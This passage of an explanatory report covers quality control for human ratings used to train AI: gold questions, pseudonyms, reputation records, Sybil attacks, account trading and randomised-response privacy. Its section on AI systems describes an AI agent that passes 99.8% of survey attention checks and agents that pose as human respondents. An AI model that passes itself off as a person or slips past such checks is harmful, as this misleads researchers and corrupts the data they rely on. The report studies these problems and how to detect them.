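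(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Using more gold questions, whose answers are known, lets the developer measure each rater's bias more precisely but leaves fewer answers for the real questions. If each rater answers ℓ questions, the best number of gold questions, k, is close to the square root of ℓ. With 100 questions per rater, nine gold questions are best, and using either one or fifty makes the error about two-thirds larger.

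Even at the best setting, the 100 answers are only as useful as 82 answers from raters whose biases the developer already knew. Nine of the 100 are answers to gold questions, and the remaining uncertainty about the rater is equivalent to losing another nine. A developer with a good record of the same people from earlier projects could avoid most of that 18% loss.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 155 students' guesses at the prices of 80 household products and on 386 people's forecasts for 245 American football games. The rule fit the football data well, but the price data required somewhat more gold questions than it predicted. The students all tended to guess too low, and comparing their guesses with one another could not have revealed this. A developer who also uses an agreement model needs fewer gold questions if the model's assumptions hold.

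The square-root rule is meant to produce the best estimates from whichever raters take part, and excluding raters requires more gold questions. For the median Community Alignment rater, who makes 67 comparisons, the rule gives about eight gold questions. With a pass mark of six, 96% of honest raters who are right 90% of the time would pass, but so would 14% of random clickers. With a pass mark of seven, only 4% of random clickers would pass, but 19% of these honest raters would fail.

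More recently, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommended using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. One reason is that raters adapt to the test. Suppose the company pays a bonus to everyone who passes. If raters had fixed habits, the test's error rate would fall exponentially as the company added questions. But a rater who knows that the test is precise can relax until she is only just above the pass mark, where luck still matters. The researchers prove that the company's loss from not seeing her effort then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 20 to 80 would reduce the loss by a factor of about 2.4. The proof assumes that raters weigh effort against pay very exactly, which few people do, so it is probably too pessimistic about ordinary workers.

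### One pseudonym or five

With 20 gold questions under one pseudonym and a pass mark of 16, an honest rater passes 95.7% of the time and a random clicker 0.6%. If the company protects its raters by changing each pseudonym after every four gold questions and sets the pass mark at three, the honest rater still passes 94.8% of the time, but the clicker passes 31% of the time. Requiring four out of four would cut the clicker's chance to 6% but would reject 34% of honest sessions.

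The last column of the table assumes that clickers supply 15% of the ratings before the test.

| Gold questions under one label | Pass mark | Honest rater passes | Random clicker passes | Clickers' share of accepted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 94.8% | 31% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 16 | 95.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Raters are also judged afresh under each new pseudonym. With five pseudonyms, a clicker has an 85% chance of getting at least one session accepted. An honest rater has a 24% chance of having at least one rejected, compared with 4% under a single pseudonym. The company pays for 20 gold answers from each person either way, but with five pseudonyms no one can combine them.

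To be as strict as before, the company would have to put 20 gold questions in every session. With 36 ordinary questions per session, gold questions would rise from 10% of the work to 36%. Numerical estimates would also become less accurate. By Liu and colleagues' formula, 100 answers split among five pseudonyms are worth only 64 answers from raters with known biases, down from 82.

A company could largely avoid this drawback by linking only the test results. It would keep a running count of each rater's gold answers, hold back her ordinary ratings until she had answered 20, and then either drop them or deliver them without a label. The laboratory would get filtered ratings that it couldn't link, but it would have to trust the company's count and couldn't remove a rater's work if she later turned out to have cheated.

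A supplier's assurance that it "uses gold questions" therefore means little without details. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) recommends that researchers report how they selected gold questions, how often the questions appeared, and what score led to exclusion. A laboratory should also ask the supplier how long each pseudonym lasts.

### Gold answers without any labels

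A laboratory that receives gold answers with no labels can still calculate the overall score. Suppose that 840 out of 1,000 are correct. If a share c of the answers comes from random clickers and the rest from honest raters, then

0.9 × (1 − c) + 0.5 × c = 0.84

so c is 15%. With 1,000 answers, chance alone could move this by about six points in either direction, which puts the share between 9% and 21%. Four times as many answers would halve the margin.

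Collecting more answers can't correct a wrong assumption about how accurate honest raters are. If honest raters get 92% of the gold questions right, an overall score of 84% implies 19% clickers. If they get 88% right, the same score implies 11%. The laboratory can reduce this uncertainty by first trying the questions on people it trusts. The overall score would also be 84% if there were no clickers and every rater was right 84% of the time.

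A score like this can justify refusing a batch or asking for a discount, but it doesn't identify individual raters. If the 15% estimate is right, a laboratory that discards the batch loses 85 honest ratings for every 15 random ones, and the honest raters may lose their pay. The laboratory can try to narrow the problem down by language, subject or delivery date, but with only 100 gold answers in a group, the margin grows to 18 points. A group with 60% correct would still stand out, since that implies about 75% clickers.

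### What gold questions miss

Gold questions measure average accuracy, so they miss raters who are dishonest only on certain subjects. A rater whom a bank has bribed to answer dishonestly about mortgages still passes 89% of the time if one of the 20 gold questions is about mortgages, and as often as an honest rater if none is.

Other questions have no right answer to test against. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* quotes a researcher who found quality control "almost near to impossible" when workers could write whatever they liked. For ratings on a scale, researchers sometimes use earlier ratings as the known answers. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) describes a pilot study of 90 video-call recordings. The researchers chose five with a wide range of scores and used them to find unreliable raters in the main study. They also repeated five videos to check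 whether each person rated them consistently.

Treating the majority's answer as correct is reasonable for a frozen picture, which bothers nearly everyone. For moral or political questions, it would make the majority's view the right answer. The dissenter from the earlier example, who matches the majority 66% of the time, would pass a 20-question test of that kind only 14% of the time.

*PrivacyAlign* audited effort instead. A language model checked whether each rater's written explanations were specific, and people then reviewed raters who had many poor explanations. If the reviewers confirmed the problem, *PrivacyAlign* removed everything the rater had submitted. Raters could hold any view as long as they explained it. But this kind of audit requires linking each rater's samples to one another, and a rater can have a chatbot write specific explanations.

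### AI systems that pass the checks

Online surveys use *attention checks*, a simpler relative of gold questions. An example is an instruction to tick a particular box. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI system that answers surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. Gold questions are no better at stopping such a system. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time passes exactly as often as an honest rater with the same accuracy, and the gold questions a reward model selects are easy for AI.

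How often AI systems take surveys unaided is less clear. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the Prolific study that Retraction Watch covered, tested 5,200 respondents. It estimated that AI agents made up 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else, though even those flagged on Mechanical Turk looked more like old-fashioned scripts than chatbots. According to Retraction Watch, the detection tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Tests of that size can't rule out an error rate of around 2% in either group.

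*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless humans may account for some of the online failures, and they were probably rarer in the in-person group, which was supervised. Both studies found large differences between platforms, so a single figure for all online surveys would be misleading.

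*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the best evidence on people who get help from a chatbot. Weekly ChatGPT users donated their chat histories, which the researchers matched with platform records of 712,930 submissions. AI had helped with only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of these workers had used it at least once. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If they submitted about as much work as the others, AI helped with roughly 13% of their submissions, so checking one submission from even a heavy user would usually find nothing.

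Workers were nearly always paid for assisted submissions, even in studies that prohibited AI. Half of the assisted submissions involved fixed choices, which the platform's detector for written answers doesn't cover. Most ratings of chatbots are also fixed choices. The 1% figure could be too low because it covers only ChatGPT and people willing to share their histories.

### What replaces attention checks

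For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about privacy in the summer of 2025. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. They recommend asking participants not to use AI, asking afterwards whether they did, recording when they copy and paste, and including short open-ended questions. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users described a sphere, while most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

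Suspected AI users also did worse on an ordinary comprehension question, perhaps because they used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. They got it right 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. This suggests that gold questions can still catch a person who uses a chatbot for only part of the work.

In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tried three commercial AI agents on the survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude completed it 35 times, but never when the survey included a request not to use AI. When asked about AI use, Claude disclosed it in 34 of its 35 completed surveys, and Perplexity's agent in 27 of 28. A direct question takes little effort to add, so researchers may as well include one, but whether it works depends on how developers have trained their agents.

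Reading answers one at a time is becoming less useful for detecting AI use. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a whole person. Combining behavioural clues from all of a respondent's answers raised the best detector's score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This requires at least knowing which answers came from the same session.

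Behavioural clues can also mislead experts. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots might have entered one of its Prolific datasets. A critic showed that the patterns weren't enough to establish this, and the researchers later accepted the criticism. Keystroke and paste records are stronger evidence, but collecting them means watching people work, which several of the Outlier complaints object to.

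Platforms now sell detection as a service. Prolific reported 100% accuracy in its own tests (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes identity verification for every participant and promises researchers double their money back for AI submissions. But the refund applies only to submissions that Prolific's own check flags, so the company pays nothing when the check misses an AI system. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* considers studies with verified identities less at risk but notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' defences against determined cheats.

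Asking for names can make the data worse. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three ways of screening 11,114 Americans who took a Pew Research Center survey in November 2024. The first used trap questions, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station, the second used a commercial screening service, and the third matched names and addresses to a voter register. Mercer treated answering yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions as a sign of bad faith.

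| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said yes to 10 or more questions, among those left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Commercial screening | 48% | 2% |
| Matching to voter register | 64% | 12% |

Only 3% of the people who declined to give their name and address answered yes that often, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Matching therefore removed many of the more careful respondents, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else. Four trap questions, which didn't require a name, did more to remove bad answers than trying to establish each person's legal identity. This result may not carry over directly to paid rating platforms, where a passport check is harder to pass than a voter match.

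## Reputation records and the price of a new identity

Companies keep *reputation records*, which are histories or scores of raters' past work, including their answers to gold questions. They use these records to decide whom to admit, how much weight to give each vote, and whom to pay or exclude. A record must be linked to a lasting pseudonym, but it doesn't need the rater's name. It protects against bad faith only if the rater can't drop the pseudonym and take another.

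### What a lasting record allows

A company can use the record to choose good raters, exclude bad ones, and remove ratings that a bad rater submitted before being detected.

Choosing good raters works even where new accounts are free, because good raters want the company to recognise them. The gain can be large, as in the earlier example of a developer who finds a perfect rater in a crowd of guessers and keeps sending her work. Excluding bad raters is harder, since it fails as soon as they come back under another name. The company can still remove a bad rater's old ratings after she opens a new account, as long as it kept the link between those ratings and the old account.

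Suppose 1,000 raters give 500 ratings each, and the company learns after delivery that a bank had bribed one of them. If every rating carries a pseudonym, the laboratory deletes her 500 ratings and keeps the other 499,500. Without pseudonyms, the laboratory must either keep her ratings or discard other raters' work along with them. Say the ratings arrived in 50 batches of 10,000. If she worked on only one batch and the company knows which, the laboratory loses 9,500 good ratings to remove her 500. If she gave ten ratings in every batch, it would have to discard the whole dataset to remove them all.

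Her 500 comparisons make up 0.1% of the total, so leaving them in is harmless if they are scattered over every subject. But if raters could choose their tasks and she chose mortgages, they might be a quarter of the 2,000 mortgage comparisons in the dataset. If honest raters prefer the better answer 90% of the time and she does so 10% of the time, the better answer wins only 70% of those 2,000 comparisons.

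The laboratory can remove a bad rater's work without being able to link everybody's ratings. It could number the rows and let the annotation company keep the only table showing who rated each one. When the company caught a cheat, it would send the laboratory a list of 500 row numbers to delete. The laboratory would learn that those rows came from one person and nothing new about the other 999 raters. But the company would have to keep the table for as long as anyone might want to remove ratings, and a thief could steal it during that time. Deleting rows also doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, so the laboratory would have to retrain at least the reward model.

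### Approval ratings on Mechanical Turk

Researchers know most about the approval ratings on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Clients could approve or reject each finished task, and workers were not paid for rejected tasks. A worker's approval rating was the percentage of their tasks that clients had approved. Clients could limit a task to workers above a chosen rating, most often 95%.

More than a decade ago, this filter seemed to be enough to get good data without attention checks. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) report in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* that it had stopped working by 2024. They gave a questionnaire about mobile phones to 305 workers recruited without a filter, 296 with an approval rating of at least 95%, and 59 "Masters", whom Amazon had picked out for good work. The questionnaire asked everything twice in different words and included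 five check questions, such as whether a person with a cancer diagnosis is likely to feel glad.

Fewer than 20% of the unfiltered workers got all five checks right, and the same was true of the workers with high approval ratings, compared with at least 90% of the Masters. The Masters' answers to the two versions of the questionnaire had an average correlation of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the other two groups it was below 0.2. A second experiment, with 647 new participants and a questionnaire about boredom, gave similar results. But of 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk, about a quarter relied on a 95% filter and only one required Masters, although requiring them raised Amazon's fee by only 5% of the worker's pay.

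A stricter filter did no better. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, recruited 600 MTurk workers who had completed more than 500 tasks and had approval ratings above 95%. They rated how well 27 pairs of opposite statements described them, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and Connect, a similar platform, people who agreed with one statement mostly disagreed with its opposite. In 26 of the 27 pairs, the MTurk workers who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite too, which happens when many people click the same part of the scale whatever the question. The result was also 26 of 27 among 400 MTurk workers recruited without a filter.

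The filter may have helped slightly, since the false agreement was generally weaker among the 600. But 61% of them failed common checks for carelessness, compared with 47% of the unfiltered workers. Kay tested the two groups seven months apart, so the workforce may have changed in between.

The most likely explanation is that clients rarely rejected work. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports figures from CloudResearch, a company that helped researchers use Mechanical Turk. Of its customers who were researchers, 49% had never rejected a task and another 38% had rejected fewer than 1%. Across 40 million tasks, the rejection rate was 0.5%, while studies of data quality typically find that 8–12% of responses are poor. If 10% of the submissions were poor and clients rejected only poor ones, they rejected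 one poor submission in 20. A worker who never read the questions would then have an approval rating of about 95%, which is the usual cut-off.

Researchers had decent reasons to be lenient. Many ethics boards require them to pay every participant, checking each submission takes time, and nobody wants to deny an honest person payment. AI companies may well reject more submissions, but clients elsewhere are lenient too. They nearly always paid the workers in Guntuku's study for AI-assisted submissions.

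The same rating could be harsh on an individual. *Managed by code* (2023), a report by the Mechanical Turk workers' group Turkopticon, quotes a worker whose rating fell to 96% after one client rejected about 57 tasks. With 57 rejections, a worker needs 5,700 tasks in total to reach 99%. Rejections stayed on the record permanently, and Amazon had no procedure for checking whether the worker had deserved them.

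A reputation record can work if the people who keep it write down what they really think. CloudResearch let researchers bar a worker from their future studies without rejecting her work, and combined these private decisions with its own tests and technical checks. The system had vetted 165,000 workers by linking their behaviour across thousands of research projects. In a trial with about 300 people per group, the workers it approved answered 5.3 of six reading questions correctly, workers with approval ratings of at least 95% answered 4.6, and those it had blocked answered 3.6. Most of the trial's researchers worked for CloudResearch, whose product they were testing, though they had published their plan in advance. Being blocked did not change a worker's approval rating, so she could not tell from it that anything was wrong.

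### Why newcomers have to pay

Good records help a company choose raters, but a cheat with a bad record can start again under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled what happens when a new identity is free. In each round, people are paired at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. If a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

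If nobody can change names, players can safely trust newcomers. The group refuses to cooperate for one round with anyone who has just cheated, and the cheat loses more from this than they gained by cheating. This punishment doesn't work if players can change names freely, because a cheat can take 2 points, pick a new name and be trusted as a newcomer again in the next round.

The group can restore order by treating newcomers badly. Newcomers cooperate, established members usually cheat them, and only then do the newcomers become established themselves. Friedman and Resnick call this paying "dues". A person who throws away a name has to pay them again, so it is better to keep the name and behave. They prove that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. If a share α of the members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average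 score per round is

1 − α / (2 − α)

instead of 1. That is a loss of about 5% when a tenth of the members leave each round, and 11% when a fifth do. Honest newcomers bear most of this cost. A company and a rater aren't two equals playing a symmetrical game, but the core of the argument needs only that a cheat can pass for a newcomer. Newcomers must then be worse off than established raters by at least what a person gains from cheating and starting again.

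Entrance quizzes, trial tasks and training all take up a new rater's time. A British man says in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that in three months on Outlier he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At his starting wage of $15 an hour, the training time was worth $180. Experts quoted in the article call unpaid training exploitation, and Outlier probably has reasons for it other than keeping cheats away. Still, anyone who came back under a new account would have to repeat it.

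The Masters badge may have been useful for a related reason. Turkopticon wrote in 2023 that it had not heard of any worker becoming a Master since 2019. If Amazon had stopped awarding the badge, every Master in Shimoni and Axelrod's experiment had an account at least about five years old, which nobody could get by registering again. In that case, even an excellent worker who joined in 2020 could not earn the badge.

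Companies could charge an entry fee instead of demanding unpaid work. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out. A $500 fee would exclude most raters in Manila but hardly deter a bank that wants a chatbot to recommend its mortgages. A deposit that raters forfeit if they misbehave costs honest people less, but someone has to hold the money and decide who misbehaved. Companies that pay raters after the work is done already hold something like a deposit. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that after they earned roughly $20–30 on Outlier, the company emailed them about a breach of policy, suspended them and paid them nothing.

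Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to give each person exactly one pseudonym for each "arena", such as one platform or a group of platforms. An intermediary checks that the person hasn't had one before, but the pseudonym is unrelated to the person's name. The group can then trust newcomers from the start, because they can't be earlier members returning under a new pseudonym. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, likewise argue that accountability usually fails because people can dispose of their online identities, not because they are anonymous. They suggest handing out pseudonyms at in-person gatherings, one to each person who attends.

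### When a ban deters

The price that a new identity must have follows from a short calculation. Suppose a person gains g in each period from rating in bad faith, and the company catches her with probability d in each period. An account then lasts 1/d periods on average, so she gains g/d from it before the ban. If a replacement costs c, each round of buying an account, cheating and getting banned brings her g/d − c. A ban therefore deters her only if

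c > g/d

The cost c includes everything she has to give up to start again, such as money, unpaid training and lower earnings as a newcomer.

Suppose someone gains $100 a week. The company tests everyone weekly with 20 gold questions and bans anyone who gets fewer than 16 right.

| Rater | Chance of failing each test | Average weeks before a ban | A new identity must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
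| Random clicker | 99.4% | 1 | $101 |
| Rater bribed to lie about mortgages, with one mortgage question in each test | 11% | 9 | $900 |
| Rater who copies a chatbot that is right 90% of the time | 4.3% | 23 | $2,300 |

If the company pays only after the test, the rater also loses her final week's gain, and the required price falls to g(1 − d)/d. That is 60 cents for the random clicker but still about $2,200 for the rater who copies a chatbot. A company that tests before it pays can therefore deter random clickers even if new accounts are almost free. Identity checks matter mainly for the kinds of bad faith that tests rarely detect.

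Doubling the chance of detection deters bad-faith raters as much as doubling the price of an identity, and it doesn't burden honest newcomers unless the stricter test also fails more of them. Neither measure will stop a sponsor for whom a changed model is worth millions. Against such a sponsor, the company has to rely on other defences, such as assigning questions to raters at random.

A new identity can also be hard to get even when it is free. Prolific says, in marketing aimed at Mechanical Turk's customers, that it invites 13% of the people on its waiting list and that 55% of those pass its checks, so about 7% of applicants get in. If each application had that chance, someone returning after a ban would have to apply under about 14 identities, on average, to get one account. But the same policy turns away about 93% of applicants, most of whom have presumably never cheated anyone.

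The condition also shows a drawback of short-lived pseudonyms. If a company gives each rater a new pseudonym every session and keeps no lasting record linking them, bans can't deter anyone, because every rater gets a new identity anyway. The company can still refuse to pay for a bad session.

### One person with many accounts

A cheat can open extra accounts without waiting to be banned. Security researchers call it a *Sybil attack* when one party poses as many. If a company assigned three accounts to each question at random, someone with 40 of the 1,000 accounts in its workforce would control the majority on about one question in 220.

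Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows why it is so hard to stop one person from posing as many. The paper is about computers on a network, but most of the argument applies to people. If no trusted authority vouches for anyone, the only direct way to prove that two accounts belong to different people is to set a task that one person couldn't do alone. Even then, somebody with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten people. If the accounts take the test at different times, one person can take it for any number of accounts. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because once there are enough colluders to satisfy the rule, they can vouch for any number of invented people.

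A company could make all its raters sit a test in the same hour to catch anyone running several accounts, since a person can read only one question at a time. That would have been a reasonable defence before chatbots, which can answer for 40 accounts at once. Douceur concludes that large systems need a central authority to certify identities. For annotation companies, that authority is usually the government that issued the rater's passport.

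Some systems implicitly depend on an authority, for example when they treat each network address as one participant. Douceur warns that such systems can fail when somebody changes how addresses work. For raters, the more common problem is that several honest people share one address.

### The trade in accounts

An identity check at registration makes it harder to invent a person, but a cheat can also use a real person's account. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch found groups on Facebook and WhatsApp that traded accounts on Outlier, Prolific and other platforms. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account registered in a rich country can earn much more for the same work. One seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. After the reporters paid, the seller demanded another $30, which they also paid. The seller then demanded $50 more and never delivered an account.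 Someone else offered access to an Indian account for $25. A man in Kenya who said he managed a team of raters complained that Outlier had "blocked my 40 accounts".

These claims come from people who wanted money or work. The first seller was a swindler, so a working account may not cost $70, and the manager had a reason to exaggerate the size of his business. If the price and the wage were both real, a buyer would recover the cost in two hours. To deter them from rating in bad faith, Outlier would need more than a 50% chance of catching them in each hour of work. But swindling raises the average cost of getting a working account. If only one seller in ten delivers, a buyer spends $700 on average to get one, and a 5% chance of detection per hour would be enough.

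Other people rent accounts and split the wages with the owner. One Kenyan worker told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half. If each person can have only one account, a ban for the worker's behaviour also locks out the owner.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who sign up are the people who do the work. The company didn't answer directly. It said that "every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work", that it uses several layers of technical safeguards, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had started banning significantly more people. The 40 blocked accounts, if they existed, also suggest that the safeguards detect some of this trade.

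Outlier's statement can be entirely accurate and the trade can still exist, because a passport shows who opened the account but not who is later using it to rate answers. Repeated biometric checks, which noyb's complaints describe as invasive, narrow this gap but establish only who was in front of the camera at the time of each check.

A person who rents an account breaks the platform's rules but doesn't necessarily rate in bad faith. She may judge every answer carefully and only want the Canadian wage. But renting damages the record, which now describes an account rather than a person. Friedman and Resnick mention earlier work showing that when people can trade names, good reputations pass to less skilled owners and become a weaker sign of quality. Removing old ratings also becomes harder. If three people shared an account and one of them clicked at random, the company must either delete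 the work of all three or try to separate their ratings session by session.

Checking the work itself partly solves this problem and doesn't require seeing anyone's face. If an account that has answered 95% of gold questions correctly for months drops to 70%, the company should stop relying on the account's old score, whether the cause is a new person, a new chatbot or exhaustion.

### Bans that hit the wrong person

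A mistaken ban does more harm when it is harder to escape. In the weekly test above, a rater who is right 90% of the time fails 4.3% of the time, so a company that bans people after one failure would remove about 43 of every 1,000 such honest raters in the first week. They could start again if new accounts were easy to open, but would lose access to the platform for good if each person could have only one identity. If the company gave a second test to everyone who failed the first, wrongful bans would fall to about two in 1,000, and it would still remove almost 99% of random clickers, one test later. A company that introduces strict identity checks therefore ought to require more evidence before it bans anyone.

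According to Turkopticon, Amazon locked a Mechanical Turk worker out of her account and her earnings for two weeks because its software had detected her and her son working on the same wifi network. She appealed but heard nothing until Turkopticon contacted Amazon on her behalf. Amazon then admitted the mistake. Kauffman (2026) also writes, in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, that the site could ban family members for sharing a network address. Kauffman is a Turkopticon organiser, so this is not independent confirmation.

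Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that hundreds of workers lost access at once in May 2024, apparently because of a fault in Amazon's payment system. Cases like these show that mistaken suspensions happen and can be hard to correct, but only Amazon could have calculated what share of all suspensions were mistaken. The EU's Platform Work Directive includes a right to written reasons and a review, which would have helped the woman with the son if she had lived in a country that applied the directive.

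### Taking a record elsewhere

A good record also ties a rater to the company that keeps it. If she leaves, she has to prove herself again somewhere else, so she may accept lower pay or worse rules to stay. Turkopticon quotes a worker with more than 210,000 approved tasks and a 99.9% approval rating who was still afraid of an unfair suspension.

Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026, and workers had about a month's notice, according to Kauffman. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) explain how workers will get their remaining pay and tax documents, and state that transaction histories will stay available until 28 January 2027, but do not mention approval ratings. A worker with 210,000 approvals would have to start as a beginner on any platform that didn't recognize those approvals.

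Companies could let raters carry their records with them. An annotation company might sign a statement that the holder answered 1,900 of 2,000 gold questions correctly, and the rater could show it to the next company. She would then have to do less to earn that company's trust. If several companies accepted the record, she would also have more to lose by acting in bad faith.

The statement would be useful to another company only if it reported how good a person's work is. A 95% approval rating from Mechanical Turk is almost no evidence of that. Gold-question scores are better, but a score of 95% on easy grammar questions doesn't predict how well someone will judge medical advice. The new company would probably still want to give a short test of its own.

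If raters choose which records to show, they will leave out the bad ones. A rater banned by one company would then join the next with no record and look exactly like an honest beginner. Companies could prevent this by sharing their lists of banned raters, which in Friedman and Resnick's terms would turn several platforms into one arena. A ban would then harm a cheat much more, but it would do equal harm to the woman whose son used the wifi, who would lose every platform at once because of one company's mistake.

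A shared record also links a rater's work across companies, even if the rater uses a separate pseudonym for each client. A later section covers ways to prove a good score without revealing the history behind it. Until companies use such methods, it is safer to let raters choose whether to carry their good records to other companies, and to keep bans within the company that imposed them unless an outsider has reviewed the evidence. Some cheats will move to another platform, where they will have to pass the newcomers' tests again.

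## Adding random noise to ratings

A developer can keep a rater's ratings linked and still hide her individual choices by recording some of them incorrectly at random. Anyone who reads the record later, including a thief, cannot be sure that a given answer is the one she gave. The developer knows how often the errors occur, so it can correct the totals. But the errors also make an honest rater look more like someone clicking at random, so the developer needs more linked ratings from each rater to tell the two apart.

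### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response* in 1965 for surveys in which people might otherwise give evasive answers. In a simple version, a rater choosing between answers A and B tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she reports her real choice. If it lands tails, she tosses again and reports A for heads and B for tails. She therefore reports her real choice 75% of the time. If anyone confronts her with an awkward answer, she can truthfully say that a coin may have picked it.

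Software can do the tossing with any probability. The rater's device reports her real choice with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and reports the other answer the rest of the time. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0 the report is a coin toss and reveals nothing. At ε = 1 it matches her real choice 73% of the time, and at ε = 3, 95% of the time.

This rule satisfies *local differential privacy*, which requires that changing the rater's real choice never changes the probability of any report by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. An observer who thought A and B equally likely beforehand can be at most 73% sure of her choice after seeing the report. An observer who knows more about her may start with different odds, but the report still can't shift them by more than a factor of 2.7.

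The same method works for scales. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) give the probability of a truthful report with K options as e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1). For a five-point scale at ε = 1, this is 40%. An untruthful report is equally likely to be any of the other four points, so "much better" becomes "much worse" as often as it becomes "slightly better".

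### Who adds the noise

With local privacy, the rater's own device adds the noise, so the annotation company never receives her real choice. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, mention that Google and Apple have collected data from users' devices this way. With central privacy, a trusted collector receives the real choices and adds noise only to what it releases, such as a total or a trained model. Central privacy protects the rater from the public and perhaps from the laboratory, but not from the annotation company, which controls her pay.

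Noise reduces accuracy much less when it is added centrally than when it is added on each device. Suppose 1,000 people give one rating each and the company wants to know how many preferred A. At ε = 1, a collector can add a single random number to the total, and the typical error is about 1.4 votes. If each device adds its own noise, the typical error of the corrected total is about 30 votes.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proved a similar difference for reward models. They assumed a simple model that scores an answer by adding up d known features with unknown weights. With n ratings, privacy adds an error to the estimated weights of the order of

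(1 / (e^ε − 1)) × √(d / n)

if the noise is local, and of the order of 1/(εn), times a factor that grows with d, if it is central. Collecting four times as many ratings therefore halves the extra error from local noise and quarters the extra error from central noise. They also proved matching lower limits, so a cleverer method can't do much better.

A trusted collector can also add the noise during training. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) noticed that swapping which answer a rater preferred changes a training step only along one direction, which depends only on the texts. They therefore randomise the step only along that direction, which needs less noise than protecting the texts as well. They trained models with up to 32 billion parameters this way and report no notable loss of quality.

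### One rating or a whole history

A value of ε usually describes the protection of one rating, and the privacy losses from several ratings add up. Qi and colleagues give the total for a person with n records as n × ε. At ε = 1 per rating, the factor limiting what an observer can learn rises from 2.7 for one rating to about 22,000 for ten, which is too high to give much protection.

Suppose a rater answers 100 questions about politics and prefers one side's answer 90% of the time. At ε = 1, her reports favour that side about 68.5% of the time. An observer who sees all 100 reports under one code and guesses her side from the majority would be wrong less than once in 5,000 attempts. Cutting the links between her reports would hide her politics, whereas the noise only hides her answers to individual questions.

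To protect a rater's full history of ratings, the noise must mask everything that person contributes. Under user-level label privacy, as defined in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the result must stay nearly the same even if all of one user's labels change. The usual guarantee for a single label is the special case in which each user gives only one label.

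Using the same rating repeatedly can also add to the privacy loss. If a developer trains on the real choices and adds fresh noise on each of three passes, the total loss is 3ε. The developer can reuse a report any number of times without revealing more if the rater's device has already randomised the choice.

Qi and colleagues' experiment shows how easily copies can weaken the protection. They took the median answers of groups of people to 94 questions from the World Values Survey, rewrote each question 20 times, and trained language models to predict the answers. Randomised response gave lower errors at most values of ε than a standard method that adds noise to the training steps. But if each rewritten copy received its own noise, as their formula implies, the most common of the 20 noisy answers would usually be the real answer, even at ε = 1. Results at high values of ε can also be misleading,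 because randomised response then changes very few labels. At ε = 9, it would change fewer than one of their 1,500 training labels on average.

### How noise changes a rater's apparent reliability

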